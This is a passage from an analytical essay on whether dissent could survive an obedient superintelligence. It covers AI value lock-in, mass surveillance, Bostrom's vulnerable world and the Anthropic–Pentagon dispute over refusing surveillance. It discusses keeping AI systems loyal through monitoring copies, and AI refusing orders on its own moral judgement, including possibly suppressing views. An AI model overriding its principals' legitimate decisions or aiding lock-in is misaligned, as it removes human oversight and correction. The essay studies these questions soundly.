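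That is probably the best argument that new moral views would still spread under an obedient superintelligence. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow two possible exceptions, the first of which they think unlikely. If certain arguments might make the AI systems disloyal, a ruler would have a reason to keep those arguments rare. He might also want to hold back a technology that threatened his control, such as AI more capable than his own. A more serious weakness is that people also suppress views for moral reasons, and better AI would remove only the practical ones. The inquisitors in Languedoc believed that heresy damned souls, so they would have had a reason to pursue the last Cathar preacher even if he had been no danger to anyone.

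Commanders who tolerate dissent may also change their policy or hand over to successors who change it. In Re's example, the government extends a surveillance machine called the Watcher in steps, each for a sympathetic reason. The machine at first reports terrorism and certain violent crimes. A week later, after some fraudsters flee with other people's savings, the government adds all felonies that carry at least ten years in prison. Then people accused of lesser crimes ask for searches that might clear them, and before long the machine reports almost every offence.

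*AGI and Lock-in* raises the similar worry that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave will almost certainly enter one eventually. At an invented rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. But a society could also make tolerance permanent, for example by giving loyal AI systems the job of protecting free speech. If this were three times as likely each year as permanent suppression, suppression would come first only one time in four. The example shows only that a promise of tolerance is more valuable when nobody can revoke it.

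### Winning: values that nobody can change

A dissenting moral view succeeds when society or its rulers change the rule it opposes. Past regimes gave dissenters an opening because they eventually weakened or ended. Previewing his chapter on the economics site Econlib in 2005, Caplan notes that Hitler's state fell in war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He argues that succession was a problem because totalitarian states had to let future leaders learn about richer and freer countries or fall dangerously behind them, and this knowledge weakened the leaders' faith in the system. He therefore feared any technology that solved the succession problem, and any move towards world government, which would leave no better country to compare with.

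According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower, but it describes his figure as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism and objects that most long-lasting regimes would not be perpetual. That objection does not apply to Caplan's estimate, which covers any such government that lasts at least a thousand years.

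The historical evidence for Caplan's forecast is mixed. *Stable totalitarianism*, another overview of the subject, claims that all totalitarian regimes have eventually fallen to outside forces, internal resistance or a drift in values. North Korea is an exception, since it has passed power from father to son twice and kept its people from learning much about the outside world. *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than age, and a ruler would gain more from not needing human supporters than from living longer.

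Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove all these openings at once. The result would be lock-in, in which nobody could displace a set of values or the institution that enforces them, and it could last for millions of years or longer. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a given person, but it doesn't require superintelligence.

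1. An institution can store its values without losing any detail.
2. It can build AI systems that pursue those values and keep pursuing them.
3. It is so much stronger than everyone else that nobody can overthrow it.

The first premise is the most secure. Laws and scriptures don't cover questions their writers never considered, but an institution could store a whole AI mind that understood its founders' wishes and could judge new cases. Copying protects the stored mind from damage. Suppose each copy of a record has a one in a thousand chance of corruption between checks. If the institution keeps three copies and corrects any copy that differs from the other two, it loses the record only when at least two are corrupted between the same checks, and the chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, the chance of loss is about one in a hundred million. This assumes the failures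 are independent, so the copies have to be far apart.

Keeping the systems loyal is harder, because they have to learn about a changing world and may change their goals as they learn. The institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind for every important decision, or brief several copies differently and treat any disagreement as a warning. Less informed copies could check the conclusions of better informed ones. If an argument still caused trouble, the institution could train simple systems to recognise it and keep it away from the others. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that even incoherent values could survive "simply by preventing philosophical progress". This would be the worst case for a new moral view, because the institution would shut out the better argument for being persuasive.

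The third premise concerns power, which wealth could supply. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider giving every person a full-time AI watcher as capable as a human. In 2022, renting enough computing power for one such watcher cost about $10 an hour. Watching 340 million people would therefore cost roughly $30 trillion a year, about as much as the American economy produces. Computing prices have fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so ten years of similar progress would cut the annual cost to between $100 billion and $5 trillion. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

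Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about the second premise than about the others, and say they cannot rule out every source of drift. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that anybody will build it. Unlike the second premise, which depends on facts about AI, the choice to build it depends on what its founders want, and they suggest that perhaps almost no one would want to enforce a goal they could never change.

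Founders might lock in their values without deciding to fix them permanently. If AI sped up technological change, people in power might want more stability just to live safely through their own lifetimes. They could secure a few decades of stability, then a few centuries, and no single step would stand out as the one to oppose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists value lock-in among the risks that can emerge from the way society adopts AI, even if no single system behaves badly.

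Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also observe that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let people change it by voting. A moral view could then win as it does in a democracy now, but the public would have lost its other means of pressure. The crowd in Leipzig won without a fair election because the men with guns did not shoot, whereas machines loyal to a government would shoot if ordered to. The people who controlled the machines would alone decide whether voting continued.

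### Winning: commanders who change their minds

Rulers sometimes adopt views that earlier rulers punished. About sixty years after Decius ordered everyone to sacrifice to the gods, the emperor Constantine made Christianity legal and favoured it, without any election or revolution. An obedient superintelligence could make this kind of conversion easier. A commander could ask it for the strongest case against his own laws, and it could write a better one than any pamphleteer could, without putting anyone at risk.

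Constantine, however, could be converted only because Christians had survived. If Decius had found every Christian and kept up the pressure, Constantine would have had no bishops to listen to. A commander who asks a machine for moral arguments does not need surviving dissenters, but the machine must produce what they would have told him. Anderson's account of moral inquiry suggests that this would be hard, since she thinks slaves' own conduct answered their owners' claims better than debate did.

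It is also unclear whether powerful inquirers would reach the same moral conclusions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it possible that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy seriously would converge on similar behaviour, perhaps because some moral claims are simply true. In that case bad values would last only where rulers refused to inquire. But even if moral inquiry converges and AI can do it well, a ruler must still choose to inquire, and one who has gone to great lengths to stay in power has an obvious motive not to.

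A change of mind can also come too late to have any effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI systems that could enforce a treaty between two countries indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. A commander could bind himself and his successors to a moral rule in the same way, and persuading him afterward that the rule was wrong would not change it.

### Winning: laws that strict enforcement exposes

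Some legal scholars argue, more hopefully, that perfect enforcement would get rid of bad laws because everyone would feel their effects. Re collects several versions of this argument in his notes. Jane Bambauer proposes what Re calls a "senator's daughter test": if a senator's daughter is as likely to be caught as "a relative nobody", lawmakers will revisit an irrational law. Eugene Volokh wrote in 2002 that if traffic cameras caught many citizens breaking a speed limit that was too low, City Hall would react.

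The argument runs in four steps.

1. Police enforce a law unevenly, so people with influence seldom suffer from it.
2. Perfect surveillance catches everyone at the same rate.
3. Influential people and ordinary voters now feel the cost of the law.
4. They demand a change, and lawmakers give way.

Re's engineer used to believe this, and the Watcher's early days seem to prove him right. On the first day it reports far more offenders than the police could arrest, and the cost of imprisoning them leads many people to protest against harsh laws. But the machine also publishes its findings, usually within three days. Publicly named offenders lose their standing and make poor campaigners. The rich and well connected ask prosecutors to spare them instead of campaigning to change the law. Employers and parents like knowing who uses drugs, and the daily lists alarm the public. Finally, offending declines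 because people know they will be caught, and the state can afford to punish a larger share of the remaining offenders. The campaign to relax the drug laws fades. Some laws are repealed, but most survive with penalties about as harsh as before.

A story can show only that this outcome is possible, and Re presents it that way. The decline in offending is an exception because it doesn't depend on the plot. If the senator's daughter knows she will be caught, she will probably obey the law, and her father won't be embarrassed by her arrest. She will lose the life she would otherwise have led, and neither of them may ever notice.

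Real cases suggest that strict enforcement can lead to the repeal of some laws. China's Covid controls restricted almost everybody at once, and the government gave most of them up soon after the protests. Sodomy laws fell on a small group that many people despised, and in Illinois weak enforcement was part of the case for repeal. Dissenting moral movements usually speak for groups like this, and strict enforcement would more likely disgrace those groups than lead to repeal.

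The argument also assumes that the commanders would let the system report their own families, would publish its findings and would answer to voters. A ruler who exempted his relatives and kept the arrests quiet would feel no pressure. If he prevented offences instead of punishing them, the public would have no arrests to object to.

### The narrowest conclusions

The table assumes an obedient superintelligence that only the commanders control, with no foreign country or rival group beyond its reach. A "named view" is one the commanders have told the system to look for.

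| | Watching only | Watching and punishing | Watching and pre-empting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming | New views keep forming | Objections to harmful rules keep forming; views that defend a forbidden way of life become rarer | Much the same as under punishment, unless technology can shape beliefs directly |
| Spreading | Slower, but only a movement that was already struggling would stop | Named views stop spreading if punishment is steady; others spread until the commanders notice | Named views stop spreading wherever the system controls how people communicate; face-to-face contact is uncertain |
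| Winning | Possible if people can still vote or persuade the commanders; protest alone cannot force them | Possible if the commanders are persuaded, or if a public, even-handed law burdens most voters | Possible for named views only if the commanders change their own minds before binding themselves |

Pre-emption leaves dissenters the least room, but it also requires the most from a government. The system must control most of the ways people meet, and the commanders must agree on what to stop and keep wanting to stop it. If they disagreed or lost interest, some recruiters would get through, and because nobody had arrested them, they could still approach others.

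## The case for surveillance and proposals to limit it

Gaps in enforcement also protect people who hide in order to hurt others. Violent groups, like persecuted ones, have used oaths, cells, couriers and night meetings, so anyone who values these gaps also has to consider the harm to the violent groups' victims.

### The Ku Klux Klan in South Carolina

Confederate veterans founded the Ku Klux Klan in Tennessee soon after the Civil War. Its members swore secrecy, rode at night and hid their faces. They whipped and killed freed slaves and their white allies, largely to stop them from voting. In March 1871, Klansmen in York County, South Carolina, hanged Jim Williams, a former slave who led a black militia company.

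Local courts convicted almost nobody, because witnesses were afraid and some jurors and officials belonged to the Klan. Congress responded with laws in 1870 and 1871 that made it a federal crime to go about in disguise to deprive people of their rights. The last of these laws also let the president suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention. Major Lewis Merrill, a cavalry officer stationed in York County, spent months paying informers and taking statements, and recorded eleven murders and more than 600 whippings and assaults. In October 1871, President Grant suspended habeas corpus in nine counties. Soldiers arrested hundreds of men, others fled the state, and many confessed and named fellow members, hoping for leniency. By 1872 Klan violence had fallen sharply.

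Merrill's informers helped the government arrest the right people, so this example supports surveillance. But many people in York County already knew who the riders were. The larger change was that officials willing to punish them replaced officials who weren't.

The objection applies less to the violence that followed. From 1874 the White League in Louisiana, and then the Red Shirts in Mississippi and South Carolina, attacked Republicans openly and mostly without masks, because the federal government was losing the will to stop them. Better surveillance would have done little to protect black voters from these attacks.

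### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much more demanding case for surveillance in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks we have avoided one partly by luck, and asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials.

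His argument runs as follows.

1. If invention continues, it may at some point give small groups or single people the power to cause mass destruction.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use that power even if it cost them their own lives.
3. Deterrence doesn't work on such people, and punishment comes too late.
4. Unless the world can keep the technology from spreading, it can survive only by stopping nearly every attempt beforehand, everywhere.

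The third and fourth steps make this different from ordinary policing. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, that is about 800 people worldwide, and a police force that stopped 99 per cent of them would still let eight attacks happen. In the recruitment model, by contrast, a government could stop a movement growing by detecting only four approaches in every hundred. A system good enough for Bostrom's purpose would therefore detect far more than it needed to end any dissenting movement its operators disliked.

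Bostrom illustrates what might be needed with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends them to an officer if it detects something suspicious. The officer can speak to the wearer or send the police. He wrote that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to about $140, covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world output. With today's population, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year. Patel's figure of $315 a year for a single camera was well above $140, but it would fall below that if the price halved twice.

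Bostrom did not recommend building the device, which he named the "freedom tag" as a deliberate echo of Orwell. He warned that such a system could entrench a despotic regime or make global totalitarianism more likely. He thought that even preparing it without switching it on carried a risk, since somebody else might activate it. He claimed only that if the urn contains a black ball of this kind, people who reject mass surveillance need some other way to survive it.

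Two parts of the argument are open to challenge. Nobody knows whether such an invention is possible, and AI that gets better at watching people may also get better at designing vaccines, filters and other defences. The system would also give its operators enormous power, and if a few people in every ten million want mass destruction, one of them could eventually run it.

### Does secrecy favour good views?

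Secrecy protects a conspiracy to murder as well as a prayer meeting. It may help harmful movements more when they try to achieve their aims, because some of them can succeed without being seen. The Klan could anonymously terrorize black voters into staying home, whereas gay Americans had to persuade courts and employers, which required some of them to give their names. Members of a closed group also hear few objections, so their mistakes can last.

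Movements that share the prejudices of powerful people, as the Red Shirts did, have less need to hide. Secrecy matters most to people without powerful allies. Many of them turned out to be right, but some hidden groups are unpopular for good reasons.

Defenders of gaps in surveillance usually reply that nobody can sort good views from bad ones in advance. The inquisitors of Toulouse and the legislators who made it a capital crime to circulate David Walker's *Appeal* were as confident in their judgment as any modern government. If today's authorities are making similar mistakes, perfect enforcement would stop people from finding out.

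This reply is right about opinions but weaker about acts. People could tell at the time that whipping a man for voting was wrong. Mill's exception for conduct that injures others would let a state pursue the Klan and leave the Baptists alone. But the exception doesn't settle every case. Walker argued that slaves had a right to resist by force, and a slave who collected weapons for that purpose was planning violence in a cause that most people would now call just.

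The strength of the reply also depends on the worst harm a hidden movement could do. Suppose twenty movements survive in the gaps in surveillance. One is right, and its success brings 50 units of benefit, while the other nineteen each do 1 unit of harm, so the gaps bring a net benefit of 31 units. If one of the nineteen instead has a chance of just over 3 per cent of doing 1,000 units of harm, the expected net benefit disappears. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates where Marlinspike and Bostrom differ. Uncertainty about which movements are right is a good reason to tolerate strange opinions and ordinary lawbreaking, but a poor reason to tolerate a hidden weapons laboratory.

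### Watching for weapons and nothing else

One compromise is surveillance that looks only for weapons and ignores opinions. A police dog trained to find drugs is somewhat similar. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Place* that a dog's sniff of a suitcase was not a search, partly because it reveals only whether the suitcase contains contraband. A machine could in principle examine far more than a dog can and still report only whether it found a weapon.

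One way to build such a system is to collect everything and have software discard whatever has nothing to do with weapons. Its operators could redirect it to opinions just by changing the software's instructions, and an obedient superintelligence would comply. They might not even need to change the instructions, since they could redefine the threat. Russia's Supreme Court, for example, put gay people's ordinary activities under a law against extremism, which required no new surveillance equipment.

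The second proposal places narrow sensors where dangerous materials have to pass. A radiation detector at a port can't record a conversation, whoever controls it. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against the sequences of known pathogens without learning anything about a customer's moral views. This is much safer for dissenters, but it works only as long as weapons require scarce materials. In Bostrom's worst case, the ingredients are common household items, so there is no checkpoint where sensors could catch them.

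### Warrants, deletion and bans

Laws can also make existing surveillance tools harder to use. Schneier and Penney, in Schneier on Security, propose bans on face recognition, limits on how much data anyone may track and keep, rules against the most invasive uses of AI, and reforms to break up what they call "state/tech cartels". They claim only that bans "can slow development", which seems about right.

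A warrant requires officers to persuade a judge, who can refuse, before they search a particular person's data. The main weakness of this safeguard in the United States is that officers can get a great deal of data without a warrant. Patel notes in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that people generally lose constitutional protection for what they share with banks, email providers and phone companies. The Supreme Court made an exception in 2018 for long-term phone location records, but agencies have also bought data without a warrant.

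In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, described how a weather app asks for its user's location and sells it. An agency can buy that record and combine it with others, he explained, and much of national security law does not count this as surveillance. Ball thinks only a shortage of analysts protected most people, and that AI ends that shortage.

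Secret interpretation can also weaken legal limits on surveillance. After 2001 the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. Its lawyers argued that all the records were relevant because some might prove useful, and a secret court accepted this argument for years.

Deletion rules protect dissenters against a later change of policy. If a state erases ordinary recordings after thirty days, commanders who notice a new movement in its tenth year cannot search ten years of conversations to find everyone who joined. The Berlin police files on homosexual men would have been much less useful to the Nazis if earlier officials had destroyed them. But outsiders cannot easily check that every copy is gone, and officials can always argue that they will need the evidence to solve some future crime.

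A ban on a tool is easier to check, since a camera network or a contract is hard to hide completely, but exceptions can weaken it. The European Union's AI Act restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, but allows it for purposes such as finding victims or preventing terrorist attacks, and doesn't cover national security. Patel worries instead that governments could use broad AI laws as weapons, for example by declaring a model that refuses to help with surveillance a "threat to national security". He would ban specific destructive uses and pass separate laws against government abuse.

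All these limits depend on someone who can enforce them against the government. They are useful where officials obey judges, but would do little against commanders who already control the courts and the machines.

### Machines that refuse

Another proposal is to train AI to refuse orders to monitor a population. People have sometimes provided this kind of check. Patel cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Software that replaces such officers might preserve that check if it is trained to refuse some orders.

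Even a well-trained AI system may lack the information to recognize that it is taking part in an abuse of power. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by someone at OpenAI on the blog Windows on Theory, describes a hypothetical tax agency staffed by AI, whose leaders order audits of their political enemies one at a time. Each AI agent sees an ordinary audit and cannot tell that the target was chosen for political reasons. The post points out that a human inspector goes home and reads the news, and so might notice the pattern.

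Governments can also choose a different system. Patel expects that by 2028 freely available models will be good enough to describe camera footage, and their users can remove any training that makes them refuse. If so, refusals by the leading companies would delay mass surveillance by a year or two at most, unless they also helped persuade the public that it was unacceptable. He thinks refusing is worthwhile because of that effect on public expectations.

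### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2025 a dispute began between the American government and a supplier that set such limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied American defence agencies since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded that Claude be available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

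The record comes largely from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The department's spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". Both statements could be true, because the data purchases Dean Ball described are often legal.

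On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, or perhaps use a 1950 law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. In early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

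Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

- **California.** On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation made under the first law. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair process and had exceeded its statutory powers. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into models it had already delivered. She made her earlier temporary order against the government permanent, according to the National Law Review's *National Security Is “Not a Blank Check”* (2026).
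- **Washington, D.C.** On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In a passage quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she said the law did not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

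The Pentagon needed to win only once, so it can still bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, though other agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, it argued that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any contractor. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. On 20 November, when the court had not yet announced a decision, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

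OpenAI made its own agreement with the department while Anthropic's was collapsing. Dean Ball understood that OpenAI's contract lacked the protections Anthropic had wanted, and that the company was relying on technical safeguards, such as a model that could recognise and refuse requests for domestic mass surveillance. A Windows on Theory post, whose author was not speaking for OpenAI, described an explicit understanding that the models would not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of purchased data about Americans. For the time being OpenAI would not work with the department's intelligence agencies, and it had promised to announce any change. The post's author thought the safeguards did not need to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes a very large number of requests and a system therefore has many chances to notice it.

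OpenAI's approach may be stronger in practice than Anthropic's was. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its defence contracts and could not see how the department used Claude. But the appeals court's reasoning seems to threaten built-in refusals even more than contract terms. The majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would manipulate the model's design to block authorised work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. Under that reading, a defence secretary could choose to label any company whose model refuses surveillance orders a supply chain risk.

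### Whether a company should hold a veto

Many people who dislike mass surveillance also dislike a company deciding what an elected government may do. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, complained in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when its supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Patel, who admires Anthropic's stand, says he would probably have declined its terms. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the military's satellite internet during a war he thought Congress had not authorised.

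However, a company can refuse to sell to the government without vetoing its policy. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and Judge Lin said the department was free to choose one. Patel adds that an election doesn't give a government the right to make people help it violate their fellow citizens' rights. These replies are convincing as long as the government has other suppliers, but much less so if one company has the only system capable of defending the country, because its refusal would then decide national policy.

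When the government has many suppliers, one company's refusal to help with mass surveillance is legitimate but easy to get round. If there is only one supplier, or if several all refuse together, refusal could stop the government, but the objection about elections becomes serious. A legislature could avoid this problem by writing the limit into law, so that voters' representatives had set it and every supplier had to follow it. Congress would then have to restrain the agencies it funds, which it did only in part after Snowden's disclosures.

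Refusal does not always help dissenters either. When Charleston's postmaster held back abolitionist papers in 1835, Amos Kendall excused him, arguing that a man's duty to his community could outweigh the law. An AI trained to act on its own moral judgement might likewise suppress a view its makers found repugnant. A rule to refuse only mass surveillance is narrower and easier to check, but a system that never made exceptions would also refuse a government facing one of the catastrophic technologies Bostrom imagines. If it did make exceptions, its makers would have to decide whom it should believe about whether an emergency was real.
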